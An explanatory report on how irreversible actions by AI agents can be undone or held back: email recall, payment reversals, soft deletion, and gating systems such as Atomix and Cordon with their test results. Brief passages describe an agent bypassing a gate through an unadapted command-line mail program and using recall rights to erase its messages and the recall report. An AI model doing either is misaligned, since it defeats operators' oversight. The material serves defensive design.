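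Anthropic also notes that it had to judge calls in isolation, because it can't reliably link separate requests into whole tasks. The estimate could therefore miss combinations such as the deletion of a file and its backup. Nor does it give the share of *tasks* with an irreversible step. If every call independently had a 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, a task of 50 calls would contain at least one with a probability of

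1 − 0.992^50 ≈ 33 percent.

Real calls aren't independent, so the true share could be well above or below a third. A customer-service agent may end every task with an email, for example, while a coding agent may never send one.

If agents make mistakes equally often in reversible and irreversible calls, irreversible calls cause half of all the damage once a mistaken one does 0.992 ÷ 0.008 = 124 times as much damage as a mistaken reversible one. That ratio is not extreme. A programmer may need a minute to fix a bad edit in a project folder, and 124 minutes is about two hours, while PocketOS spent days recovering from one call.

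Agents may make fewer mistakes on irreversible calls, or people may check those calls more carefully. Anthropic found that 80 percent of all calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, but it doesn't report that figure separately for the 0.8 percent of calls that were irreversible. To work out how much of the harm comes from irreversible calls, we would need the error rate and the average loss for each kind of call.

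## Sent messages, payments and deletions in third-party systems

Whether an email to a customer is irreversible depends largely on the company that runs the mailbox. The same is true of payments and stored files, where the provider's rules determine what can be undone, who has to agree and how long it remains possible.

### Messages

Mail services have two ways of taking a message back. A *delayed send* holds the message at the sender's provider for a short time so the sender can cancel it. A *recall* is an attempt to delete a message that has already arrived.

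Gmail's Undo button can stop a message only before it is sent. The University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail* explains that the button works because Gmail waits before sending. Levine's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (2023) gives the wait as five seconds by default and 30 at most. During the wait, the sender can cancel without anyone else's agreement, and there is nothing to undo afterward because nobody has received the message. Thirty seconds may be enough for a program to check the recipient, but not for a colleague to review the text. The button is also part of Gmail's own apps, so an agent that sends mail through another program may not get the delay.

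Microsoft's mail service, Exchange Online, lets senders recall messages. According to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, the service looks for the message in each recipient's mailbox and permanently deletes it, by default even if the recipient has read it. It keeps trying for up to 24 hours. Senders can normally recall messages up to a year old, according to Neowin's *Microsoft announces new updates for Message Recall feature in Exchange Online*, and administrators can set that limit anywhere from five minutes to ten years.

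Until recently, message recall worked only within one organization. In August 2026 Microsoft began to extend it to messages between organizations, on terms set out in its *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026). The feature is off by default, and a recall succeeds only if the recipient's administrator put the sender's organization on a list of trusted ones before the mistake. Otherwise the sender gets a notice that the recall is not permitted, according to Petri's *Exchange Online to Add Cross-Tenant Message Recall with Admin-Controlled Trust*. This is useful between a parent company and its subsidiaries, but it won't help with customer 3388, who probably uses a private address.

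Even a successful recall can miss copies. The software can delete a message that a mailbox forwarded automatically within the organization, but not one that the recipient forwarded by hand. Investigators can also still find the recalled message if the mailbox is under a legal hold, which preserves its contents as possible evidence.

Recall also lets the sender's account delete mail from other people's mailboxes. Recipients get no notice of this by default, according to Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024), and mailbox audit logs don't show it. Exchange sends a report to the mailbox that started the recall, and administrators can trace the request, but an agent with full access to that mailbox could delete the report. An operator who gives an agent recall rights so that it can correct its mistakes also lets it remove up to a year of its own messages from colleagues'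 inboxes.

### Disclosed information

Once a recipient has read a message, neither a delayed send nor a recall can undo that. Deleting the closure email won't bring back a customer who has signed up with a competitor.

Disclosing confidential information is the clearest case of an effect with no inverse. Suppose the agent had attached customer 2041's last invoice to the email, since 2041 had asked for the closure. Customer 3388 would then know what a stranger with the same name buys and where that person lives. Unlike a payment of 120 euros, that knowledge can't be returned. The company can ask the customer to delete the file, but it can't check whether they did or whether anyone else saw it.

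Sometimes the company can make the information useless instead. If an agent publishes a password, changing the password solves the problem, provided nobody used the old one in the meantime. A medical diagnosis or a date of birth can't be changed.

An agent can also disclose private data without sending a message. Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) point out in *NaSh* that code from a language model may leak such data through an ordinary request to an outside service. Their example is a request whose parameters include the user's SSH private key, a secret that can give access to other computers. The request may only look something up, so a system that classifies reads as harmless would allow it. They suggest tracing which local files the parameters came from and asking the user before the request is sent. Both steps have to happen first, because once the request is sent, the secret is on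 someone else's server.

### Card payments

Money is easier to return than information, but the procedure depends on how the money moved. With a card payment, the customer's bank usually *authorizes* it first, which reserves the amount, and then the seller *captures* it, which collects the money.

Before capture, the seller can cancel an authorized payment. Stripe, which processes payments for other businesses, lists no charge for this in *Refund and cancel payments*. If the seller does nothing, the authorization eventually expires, and Stripe (2025) introduced a separate label for payments that end this way. This is unusual, because nearly every other mistake an agent can make stands if no one acts.

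After capture, the seller has to issue a refund. Stripe keeps its fee for the original payment, and the customer sees the money about five to ten business days later. A refund made shortly after the charge may instead go through as a *reversal*, which removes the original charge from the customer's statement. A reversal is close to a perfect inverse of the charge, even under a definition that compares bank statements as well as balances.

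Stripe won't refund more than the original charge or send the money to a different card. It enforces these two rules for all its customers, and they work like a small declared footprint. They would stop an agent that added a zero to the refund, but not one that refunded the wrong customer.

In the account closure, the mistake is itself a refund, so the company has to cancel that refund. Stripe allows this for some card refunds, but only by hand in its web dashboard, within a short period, and if the refund did not go through as a reversal. A program that runs a saga therefore can't carry out this compensation. A person has to notice the mistake and log in before the period ends. After that, the company can only ask the customer for the money or, if it has permission, charge them again.

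A cardholder can also *dispute* a charge by asking the bank that issued the card to take the money back. The seller can accept or contest the dispute, and the card network's rules determine how the banks settle it. A dispute could help a person whose shopping agent bought the wrong thing, but it can't help the company, because a seller can't dispute a refund it made.

Sometimes two parties remedy the same mistake. Stripe warns that if a business refunds a direct debit while the customer's bank is opening a dispute, the customer may receive the money twice. Although each party acted reasonably, someone then has to find and correct the duplicate payment.

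### Transfers

A bank transfer gives the payer less control. According to the European Central Bank, payments under the European scheme for instant euro transfers must be executed within 10 seconds. Once the money has arrived, the payer can only ask for it back. The European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SCT and SCT Inst Scheme Rulebooks* (2025) distinguishes two procedures for this.

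A *recall* covers duplicate payments, technical errors and fraud. The payer's bank must start it within 10 banking business days, or within 13 months for fraud. The recipient's bank may return the money on its own authority if the law or an agreement with the recipient allows it.

If the account number or amount was wrong, the payer can only make a *request for recall*, within 13 months of the debit, and the recipient decides whether to return the money. In both procedures, the recipient's bank has 15 banking business days to answer. If the recipient doesn't reply, the bank must report a refusal.

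The first procedure can help when an agent sends the same transfer twice. If the agent confuses two customers with the same name and pays the wrong one, it has used a wrong account number, so the payer depends on the recipient's goodwill to get the money back.

The European Payments Council's *Guidance On Reason Codes For SCT Inst R-transactions* (2024) lists several reasons for a refusal: the recipient objects, the account is closed or no longer holds enough money, or there are legal obstacles. If the recipient objects or has spent the money, the payer has to approach them directly. Even a successful request may return less than the original sum, because the recipient's bank can deduct a fee, including any loss from converting the money into another currency and back.

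The European Central Bank notes that the rules now permit only one recall for each instant transfer. Software therefore cannot keep trying until a recall works, although the planning definition of strong reversibility assumed that an agent could repeat an action until it succeeded.

The same rulebook, in force since October 2025, removed the scheme's maximum amount per transfer. The bank or the agent's operator therefore has to set any limit on how much an agent can lose in one transfer.

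The law firm McGlinchey describes payments through FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's instant payment service, as irrevocable, but the Federal Reserve Banks (2024) provide a message that a bank can use to request a return. "Irrevocable" here means that the sender has no right to get the money back, although the recipient may still return it.

A transfer on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, has no bank that could pass on a request to return the money. Once the network has confirmed the transfer, normally only someone with the recipient's private key can send the funds back. If the agent sent them to a mistyped address, it may be that no one has that key.

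| Payment | Who can reverse it | Time limit | Possible residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment before capture | Seller | Until capture | None |
| Card payment after capture | Seller, or the banks after a dispute | Depends on the card network | Processing fees |
| Refund to a card | Seller, by hand and only for some refunds | A short period | None |
| Instant euro transfer sent twice | Recipient, sometimes the recipient's bank | 10 banking business days | Fee |
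| Instant euro transfer to the wrong account | Recipient | 13 months | Fee, or the whole amount |
| Blockchain transfer | Recipient | None | Network fees, or the whole amount |

### Payments started by agents

None of the European reasons for recalling a payment covers an agent that misunderstood its instructions. EU law does require a payer's bank to refund an *unauthorized* payment by the end of the next business day, as the European Payments Council's clarification paper notes. But a user who let an agent shop for them authorized it to pay, so it is unclear whether a purchase that went beyond the instructions would qualify for a refund.

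The bank may also lack the evidence to decide. It may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). In November 2026, speakers at a US banking conference were still discussing how banks could verify the shopper's authorization. Meanwhile, Mastercard and Visa are both developing ways for agents to make purchases (Sataua, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, 2026).

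A declared footprint, meaning a record of what the user allowed, such as a type of product and a maximum price, would supply the missing evidence. Nobody can show that an agent exceeded its instructions unless someone wrote them down, so undo may depend on advance limits here, although the two are usually presented as alternatives.

### Deletions

Storage providers mean different things by "delete":

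- *Soft deletion* hides the data but keeps it for a retention period, during which the customer can restore it. Railway now does this with deleted volumes for two days. Google Cloud Storage offers it for files, with a period that the customer can set.
- *Versioned storage* keeps the earlier versions of each file. In Amazon's S3 service with versioning switched on, an ordinary delete request only places a marker on top of the old versions, and removing the marker brings the file back. This has no deadline unless the customer has set a rule that clears out old versions.
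- *Permanent removal* erases the data at once, as far as the customer is concerned. An S3 request that names a particular version does this to that version.

With the first two, the account holder can restore the data without anyone else's consent, which puts them in a much stronger position than a payer. But an agent often works with the account holder's credentials, which weakens this protection. In S3, adding one parameter to a delete request makes the deletion permanent, whereas anyone with access could reverse it otherwise, so an operator has to check whether the agent's permissions cover both kinds of request.

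Restoring a file doesn't undo what happened while it was missing. A program that found customer 3388's folder empty may have removed the customer from an archive, and a colleague may have told the customer that the documents no longer exist.

The copies that make a deletion reversible also make a disclosure harder to contain. If an agent uploads a confidential file to a shared folder, its operator wants every copy deleted, but a service that retains deleted files for 30 days will retain this one too. The operator may therefore want long retention for files the agent deletes by mistake and none for files it uploads by mistake, but the storage service can't distinguish between the two.

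### The residue of the mistaken closure

How much of the mistaken account closure remains depends mostly on when somebody notices. Assume that the company uses Stripe, that the storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days, that customer 3388 has a private Gmail address, and that the company makes the best use of every remedy:

| Effect | Residue if noticed within minutes | Residue if noticed after two months |
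|---|---|---|
| Balance set to 0 | None | Anything other programs did because of the 0, such as ending the subscription |
| 120 euros refunded | None, if a person cancels the refund in time | A new charge and its fee, or 120 euros that the customer won't return |
| Three files deleted | None | The files, unless the company has its own copies |
| Email sent | A second email and perhaps a worried customer | Whatever the customer did after reading the first email |

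The first column applies only if someone finds the mistake almost at once, even though all six steps have succeeded and no program has reported an error. The customer is most likely to notice, and learns of the closure from the email. The email, which is the hardest effect to undo, may therefore also be the one that reveals the mistake. If the company had suppressed it for being hard to undo, the refund and the deletions might have gone unnoticed until the deadlines for reversing them had passed.

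The second column also includes losses that didn't arise from the agent's own calls. For example, the company may have failed to bill the customer for two months.

### Undo calls with deadlines

The company must currently check each provider's help pages to find out how long it has. Gyawali and colleagues propose that services include this information in their replies. NaSh is their design for a shell (a program for giving a computer commands) that accepts instructions in ordinary language. It keeps the old versions of files that a command changes so that the user can restore them. It can't undo calls to outside services, so it blocks them unless the user permits them.

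The proposal would give outside services an undo of their own, in two parts:

1. The developer of a service writes an undo routine for each operation. What it does depends on the service. Some operations may be reversible only for a limited time, some may be reversible without a refund of the price, and some may have no undo.
2. The reply to each call includes an *undo context*, which contains the conditions for undoing the call, such as a deadline, and the information needed to start the undo.

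Services often call other services. A service that does so would combine the contexts it receives, add any limits of its own and pass the result to whoever called it. For deadlines, Gyawali and colleagues suggest choosing the earliest. If d1 to dn are the deadlines of the calls it made and d0 is its own, then

combined deadline = min(d0, d1, …, dn).

Suppose the company builds a service that closes accounts, and all its calls take effect at 10:00. The billing database can undo its change until a nightly program runs at midnight. The payment service allows 30 minutes, the storage service 30 days and the mail service 30 seconds. To undo the whole closure, the company must therefore act within 30 seconds of 10:00. If the mail service had no undo, nobody could ever fully undo the closure.

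That single deadline is right for anyone who wants a complete undo, but a list with one deadline per effect would be more useful. One minute after ten, the company can still cancel the refund, and it can restore the files for another month. From the list, the company could also see that the email makes the overall deadline so short. If it moved the email to a separate, later step, it would have half an hour to check everything else. Each deadline should also leave time for the undo request to reach the service, because a request that arrives one second late may fail.

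An undo context would also need to state who decides whether an action is undone. A European payer has 13 months to ask for a misdirected transfer back, but the recipient can refuse. A Gmail user has at most 30 seconds to cancel an email but needs no one's consent. Software that compared only the deadlines would therefore rate the transfer as safer, although it is the riskier action.

Gyawali and colleagues present this as an idea for future interfaces and have not built it. For it to be adopted, providers would have to write the undo routines and keep the data those routines need. Stripe and Microsoft already offer parts of it, such as a status that shows whether a payment can still be cancelled and a report on whether a recall worked, but each company uses its own format.

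The undo context is also of limited use because it arrives with the reply, after the agent has acted. An operator can use it to see how soon someone has to review the action, but software that decides whether a call should go ahead needs the same information beforehand, for example from a published description of the service or from a trial request that changes nothing.

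## Holding back irreversible actions until a task is checked

Gmail's undo button works because Gmail hasn't sent the message yet. An operator can likewise hold back any irreversible action until a person or a program has checked the task it belongs to, which is called *gating*. Gating depends on *mediation*, which means routing every action through software that can record, delay or refuse it. If the company had gated the refund and the email in the account closure, the wrong customer number would have produced two entries in a queue, and the company could have deleted them without harm.

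Gray's rule already takes this approach by postponing real actions until the transaction commits. The rule is harder to apply to an agent, because a task may run through several services, last for minutes and depend on replies to the actions that the software is holding back.

### The output commit problem

Many fault-tolerant systems keep programs correct when machines crash by saving checkpoints and returning to one after a failure. As Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, returning to a checkpoint doesn't undo effects on the outside world, such as a character already printed on paper.

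Suppose a cash machine pays out 120 euros and crashes before it saves any record of the payment. It restarts from an earlier checkpoint, finds no record of the payment and may pay again. To prevent this, a system must not release an output until it can recover the state that produced it, whatever fails later. Researchers call this the *output commit problem*.

One solution is to save a checkpoint before each output. Another, with less overhead, is to log every event that the program couldn't reproduce by itself, such as an incoming message, and to replay these events from an older checkpoint after a crash. For an AI agent, the log would have to include the model's replies, because the same prompt may produce a different reply during replay. Either way, the output waits while the system writes to storage. *A Survey on the Evolution of Stream Processing Systems* (2020) describes the same requirement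 in programs that process continuous flows of data and equates it with publishing every output exactly once.

Fault-tolerant systems hold an output only until the record behind it is safely stored, which usually takes a fraction of a second. This protects against losing the state, but not against errors in it. The agent that closed the wrong account never crashed, so such a system would have saved its state and released the email. To guard against mistakes, the software has to hold the output until a check has passed, and the check may have to cover the whole task.

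### Outboxes and reservations

A program can hold back an effect by storing the request locally before sending it. Richardson's *Pattern: Transactional outbox* (2025) describes a service that has to change its database and also send a message. If the service sends the message during the transaction, the transaction may still abort. If it waits until after the commit, it may crash before sending the message. The service therefore writes the message to a table in the same database, the *outbox*, as part of the same transaction. A separate program, the relay, then sends the messages in the table.

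In the account closure, one transaction would set the balance in row 3388 to 0 and add the refund and the email to the outbox. If the transaction aborts, the database undoes all three changes and the relay has nothing to send. If it commits, the relay sends both messages. If the relay crashes after sending a message, it may send it again when it restarts, so the receiver has to recognize duplicates. A developer may forget the outbox and call the mail service directly.

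An outbox guarantees that a request goes out, but not that the receiver accepts it. The payment service may refuse the refund after the balance has already gone to 0. *Try-confirm-cancel* reduces this risk by asking the provider to reserve something first. Pardon and Pautasso (2014), in *Atomic Distributed Transactions*, illustrate it with a journey on two airlines, where the traveller wants both flights or neither:

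1. *Try*: The client asks each airline for a seat. An airline that has one reserves it and returns a link with an expiry time.
2. *Confirm*: If both airlines have reserved a seat, the client sends a confirmation to each link and the airlines bill the traveller.
3. *Cancel*: If one airline has no seat, the client cancels the other reservation. An airline that hears nothing before the expiry time cancels by itself.

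Under the Try-Confirm/Cancel protocol, a trip is cancelled by default if the client crashes before confirming it. A card authorization works similarly. Oracle supports the protocol in its transaction software, and its *Try-Confirm/Cancel Transaction Protocol* notes that cancelled resources go back into the inventory.

A transaction can still end up only partly confirmed if its reservations expire at different times. Suppose the first airline holds its seat until 10:15 and the second until 10:20, and the client confirms both at 10:17. The second airline books the seat, but the first has already released its own, so the traveller has only one of the two flights. Pardon and Pautasso propose a coordinator that handles the confirmations, reports which ones succeeded and leaves the rest to a person. The coordinator can also give up early if any reservation is about to expire. The earliest expiry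 time therefore limits how long a check of the whole trip can take.

Reservations also need the provider's cooperation. While an airline holds a seat for an agent, it can't sell that seat to anyone else, so it has a reason to keep the hold short. Ordinary email has no reservation step.

### How Atomix decides when to release an action

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine several of these methods in a layer between agents and their tools. The tools themselves don't change. Instead, someone writes an *adapter* for each tool, a short piece of code that names the resources a call reads or changes, called its *scopes*, and assigns the call to an effect class. The class determines how Atomix treats the call:

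| Effect class | Examples | During the task | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Database writes, refundable bookings | Runs at once | Becomes final | Atomix compensates |
| Bufferable | Local file writes, data in memory | Waits | Runs | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Emails, transfers | Waits | Runs | Atomix discards it |

In the account closure, changing the balance is reversible, while the refund and the email are irreversible. The file deletions are reversible only if the storage service keeps deleted files, which the adapter's author has to know. If it does, the task goes as follows:

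1. The agent works through its steps. Atomix changes the balance and deletes the files at once, and records how to reverse both. It holds the refund and the email and tells the agent that they are queued.
2. The *orchestrator*, the program that runs the agent, *seals* the transaction when no call is still in progress. The list of scopes and effects is now fixed, and any attempt to add to it aborts the transaction.
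3. Atomix waits until earlier transactions on the same resources have finished.
4. It checks whether anything the agent read has changed in the meantime. If so, it aborts and schedules a new attempt.
5. It runs a *pre-commit hook*, an optional test supplied by the operator.
6. If the test passes, Atomix commits and sends the refund and the email in the order in which the agent requested them. If not, it aborts, discards both, and restores the files and then the balance.

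For the third step, Atomix gives each read and each effect an *epoch*, a number that fixes its place in a single order. Let e(T) be the highest epoch in transaction T. The orchestrator keeps a *frontier* for each resource, and may raise it to a given epoch only when every transaction with a lower epoch that touches the resource has committed or aborted. T may commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or changed.

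Suppose another agent is correcting the balance in row 3388 in a transaction with epoch 5, and the closing agent's transaction has epoch 7. Even if the closing agent finishes first, the row's frontier can't reach 7 until the correction has ended, so the refund stays in the queue. Once the correction commits, Atomix detects that the balance has changed since the closing agent read it. The closing agent starts again with the new balance and doesn't refund the old one. Transactions on other rows don't wait.

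This ordering applies only to work that goes through Atomix. Reversible changes take effect immediately, and any other program can read them before the commit. The company's nightly program could still act on the 0 in row 3388, even if Atomix restored the 120 a minute later.

### How well the gate worked

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the gate on a task that sends an email. They arranged for the task to abort in five ways: a tool failed, a call timed out, the agent had read outdated data, the pre-commit hook refused, or the runtime had tried several plans in parallel and chosen a different one. With 100 trials of each, every method had 500 chances to send an email that should not have gone out:

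| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix with the email tool misclassified | 300 |
| Saga | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so the gate didn't achieve its zero by blocking everything.

The results are multiples of 100 because each method either always or never leaked after a given kind of failure. Checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's state and runs its steps again, leaked after every tool failure and every timeout but in no other case. The percentages depend on which five failures the researchers chose, so they don't estimate how often agents would send wrong emails in practice. The results confirm that a saga is unsuitable for email, because its compensations start only after the message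 has been sent.

Two older methods matched Atomix here, but only because the researchers had written special code for the email tool. Try-confirm-cancel needed about 50 lines of code per tool and the locking method about 30, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter. In another test, try-confirm-cancel covered only database rows, and emails from rejected plans were still sent.

The gate was less important for recovering from faults. On retail tasks from tau-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the model and a 30 percent chance of a fault in each call, Atomix completed 57 percent of tasks cleanly, meaning without leftover changes, duplicates or failed compensations. Checkpoint replay completed 53 percent cleanly, and six other methods completed between 0 and 7 percent. Each method was tested on 30 tasks, so the top two differed by only one task. They were also statistically tied in a larger comparison of 114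 runs with a 10 percent fault rate.

A fault rate of three calls in ten is a deliberate stress test. When faults came in bursts and affected about 12 percent of calls, agents without protection completed 60 percent of tasks cleanly, and agents with Atomix completed 67 percent. An operator whose tools rarely fail would have little reason to install Atomix for recovery alone.

Mohammadi and colleagues also tested these difficulties together. Four agents competed for two orders while calls failed, and each agent had to send a confirmation. At the 30 percent fault rate, Atomix completed 65 percent of runs without an error, and three alternatives completed 62 or 63 percent. But each alternative had a drawback. One locked the whole workflow and made agents wait, another rejected conflicting work, and try-confirm-cancel needed more code for each tool.

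### Wrong declarations and missing adapters

All of this assumes that the adapters are correct. The researchers deliberately put mistakes into them and ran 200 trials of each:

| Mistake in the adapter | Conflicting changes | Irreversible actions leaked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Scope too broad | 0 | 0 |
| Scope too narrow | 66 | 0 |
| Wrong effect class | 0 | 17 |
| Compensation missing | 0 | 35 |

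A scope that is too broad only makes other transactions wait unnecessarily, but one that is too narrow can keep Atomix from detecting a conflict. If the adapter for the billing tool lists the customer's balance but omits the total that the tool also updates, Atomix will let two agents change the total at the same time. Only the missing compensation raised an alert, so an operator could run an adapter with too narrow a scope or the wrong class for months without noticing. Although the adapters describe tools rather than tasks, someone still has to write these declarations in advance.

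The orchestrator can also make mistakes. When it raised the frontier too early, all 200 test transactions committed out of order, and when it never raised the frontier, all 200 were stuck.

Atomix can't hold a call that doesn't pass through an adapter. An agent with a command line could send an email with any mail program installed on the machine, bypassing the gate on the official email tool. An operator therefore has to close off other routes before the agent starts, just as they do to protect undo data.

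### Cordon's check of the whole task

Atomix leaves it to the pre-commit hook to check whether an agent did the right thing. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed around that check. In its main example, an agent investigating an outage reads log files that happen to contain an API key, which gives programs access to a service. The agent then summarizes the logs, writes a note and prepares a message to the on-call team on Slack, a workplace chat service. Each step is normal for such a task, so checking one call at a time would probably allow them all, even though together they may post the key to everyone in the channel.

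Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction and collects what it needs for a decision at the end:

- *Shadow state* is a separate view of the workspace that receives the agent's changes. The agent sees its own edits, but nobody else does until the commit.
- The *effect outbox* holds messages, network requests and other external actions.
- A *lineage graph* records which earlier results went into each later result, file change or message. The Slack message stays linked to the log file even if the summary has reworded everything.

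The condition for committing a task T is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

T may commit only if it satisfies the current constraints C, all its external effects E are still on hold, and its local writes W and deletions D can still be rolled back. The constraints are what the user wants, what the agent is authorized to do and what the operator's policy allows. If T commits, Cordon copies the shadow state into the real workspace and releases the approved effects. Otherwise, it discards the shadow state and the held effects.

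Shadow state lets the check examine the agent's actual changes rather than its requests. In one test, a routine-looking helper command added data to a configuration file for SSH, which controls remote access to computers. The write wasn't visible in the request, but it appeared in the shadow state, and Cordon blocked it. In another test, Cordon stopped a cleanup command because it deleted too many files, even though it stayed inside a folder that the agent was allowed to change.

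Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows of this sort. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Defences modelled on existing ones, such as permission checks, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 in time, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit. The comparison somewhat favours Cordon, since the researchers designed the workflows around risks that span several steps, and the result doesn't cover risks that the policy fails to describe. Cordon didn't measurably reduce performance on ordinary tasks. Agents scored 90.0 percent with it and 87.5 percent without it on part of tau-bench, and 100 percent both ways on part of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

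How much approval slows a workflow depends on who approves. The 45 workflows took 25.55 seconds on average without Cordon and 31.35 seconds when someone approved each risky step, with 45 approvals in all. Excluding the time spent waiting for approval, runs with Cordon were about a quarter shorter than runs without it, so an approval must have taken about 12 or 13 seconds. A colleague who has to look up two customers with the same name would need longer, and might not be available immediately. When the reviewer rejected every risky step, the average fell to 23.64 seconds because the runs ended early.

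### When the agent needs the real reply

An action on hold can't return a real result. When an agent requests a refund, Atomix returns a placeholder, and the agent has to carry on as if the refund will succeed. This is enough for an email that promises a refund soon, but not if the email has to quote the payment service's reference number, or if the agent should switch to a bank transfer when the card has expired. Database researchers had the same problem when users needed to answer a question that the system was still holding back.

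Where a provider offers reservations, they solve this, because the airline's reply is real even though the booking isn't final. Otherwise, the operator can divide the task, check and release the refund first, and let the agent continue with the actual reply. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend transactions that cover one phase of an agent's work, not a whole long workflow. But each time the operator divides a task, they release an irreversible action before the later steps have run. If the agent opens the customer's contract only in the second phase and sees an unfamiliar address, the refund has already gone to the wrong person.

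Placeholders can also mislead people. An agent that receives a "queued" reply may tell a customer that the money is on its way, and the transaction may then abort. Cordon treats the agent's final answer to the user as an external effect and holds it with the others. That works for a report at the end of a task, but not for a conversation in which the customer expects an answer to each message.

### Releasing two actions together

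Even after a successful check, there is no guarantee that the refund and the email will both go through. Atomix releases held actions one after another. If the payment service accepts the refund and the mail service then rejects the email, the transaction is half committed. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then records which actions went out and which failed.

Mohammadi and colleagues argue that no layer above the tools can remove this problem. The payment service and the mail service would each have to guarantee that they can complete their part before either does so, and ordinary web services don't offer this guarantee. A database can make many changes permanent with one write to its log, but two companies don't share a log.

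The order of release therefore matters when an action fails. If the email announcing the refund goes out first and the refund then fails, the customer has written confirmation of a refund that never happened. If the refund goes first and the email fails, the customer has the money but no explanation, which is easier to fix. Atomix releases actions in the order the agent called them, so an operator who cares about this has to make sure the agent requests the refund before the email.

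### Checks that are out of date by release

The longer an action waits, the more likely it is that the facts behind its approval have changed. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. One agent asks to spend 1 credit, and the request goes to a human reviewer. While the reviewer is deciding, another agent spends 1 credit, which is also within the limit. The reviewer then approves the first request, bringing the total to 11 credits, although each decision was correct when it was made.

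The software can reserve the last credit when the request goes to the reviewer and turn the second agent away, but this blocks other work until the reviewer decides. It can instead check the budget again just before release. If the credit is gone by then, the software refuses the first agent despite the approval, and the reviewer's time is wasted.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, observed the problem in a system where several coding sessions share files. While one session's change to a file was waiting for approval, another session saved a newer version. The runtime then carried out the approved change and overwrote the newer work. It had checked who was asking, which file was involved and whether the permission was still in force, but not whether the file was still the version the approval referred to. In a separate test, tying each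 approval to a particular version of the file blocked all 160 conflicting overwrites.

Version checks are safe but block a lot of harmless work. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), Zheng, Long and colleagues consider an agent that wants to publish a data snapshot that has passed validation. Before the agent acts, the version number changes if someone adds an audit note, which leaves the snapshot safe to publish, but also if the snapshot fails a new validation, which makes it unsafe. The researchers compared a version check with one that directly tests the conditions for the action, such as "validation has passed." When the intervening changes were harmless, the version check blocked 80 percent of actions and the condition check blocked none.

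However, the condition check covers only the conditions that someone wrote down. The researchers tested five dangers that those conditions didn't cover, and the check let all five through. One was the deletion of a file that another job had just started to reference. The version check caught three of the five but missed this one, because the reference was in a different table and the file's own version number hadn't changed.

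The check was also more reliable when the runtime kept the version number itself, with no unsafe writes. When the check relied on the number in the model's request, 4.9 percent of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models wrote a different number from the one they had read.

After a failed check, the agent usually has to redo some work. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) proposes refusing the outdated action and restarting the task from a saved point with current information. According to the paper, this wastes computation but does not reduce safety. It may also waste a review, since the new attempt needs a new approval. What the software tells the agent also affects whether it repeats the unsafe action. In a test by Zheng and colleagues with small open models, agents tried the same unsafe action again in 48 percent of cases when told only that the version had changed, but in 1.6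 percent when told which condition had failed and given the current value.

A final gap remains when the action takes place in someone else's system. A database can test a condition and change a row in one step, but the company can't do this with a payment service. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, software that requested authorization from a separate service and then wrote to the database made unsafe writes in 9.1 percent of trials, because permission was withdrawn between the two steps. The researchers had timed the withdrawals to cause this, and with random timing the rate was at most 0.5 percent. A pilot with GitHub in *Matoi* (2026) has the same limitation. The software checks permission immediately before it sends a request, but it can't cancel the request if permission is withdrawn a moment later, and it can't determine exactly when GitHub will act on it.

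### Judging the batch

None of these mechanisms would have detected that 3388 is the wrong customer. The closure has all its parts, nobody else is working on the row, and the balance hasn't changed since the agent read it. Mohammadi and colleagues confirmed this limit by giving Atomix 22 transactions that were technically sound but wrong in content. Atomix committed all 22 at first, but none after they added a suitable pre-commit hook. Cordon's checks for leaked secrets and mass deletions would probably also pass the closure, since it deletes only three files.

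A simple hook that compares the customer number in each held action with 2041 would be enough here. Someone has to obtain the number 2041 independently of the agent, as with a footprint. A person has to check for errors that are harder to describe in advance, such as giving the right customer a refund the company doesn't owe.

Reviewing held actions together is easier for that person than approving each call as it comes. The reviewer sees the refund, the email and the recorded changes side by side, and can notice that the email mentions a cancellation the customer never asked for. There is also less to review, because most of an agent's work never reaches the gate if about 0.8 percent of calls are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated. But a reviewer who sees only a familiar name and a plausible sum will approve the closure of 3388, so the list has to include the original request and show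 that the search found two customers.

The operator also has to decide how long each kind of action can wait. A refund can usually wait an hour for a careful reviewer, but the message in Cordon's outage example has to alert the on-call team while the service is down. There may only be time to check such a message with a program that looks for secrets.

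## Recovering when an action's outcome is unknown

Even after an action passes its check, the company may not find out whether it took place. Suppose the agent is now closing the right account, number 2041, which also has a balance of 120 euros. The software sends the refund request to the payment service, gets no reply, and stops waiting after 30 seconds. The agent sees the same timeout whether the service never received the request or made the refund and then lost the connection before it could reply. Engineers call the second case a *lost acknowledgement*.

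### Retrying or compensating without knowing

The software can send the refund again or leave it, which gives four cases:

| | Send it again | Leave it |
|---|---|---|
| The first refund went through | Customer receives 240 euros | Correct |
| The first refund didn't go through | Correct | Customer receives nothing |

Stripe doesn't let refunds exceed the original charge, so it would block the second refund if the customer had paid 120 euros, but not if they had paid 300.

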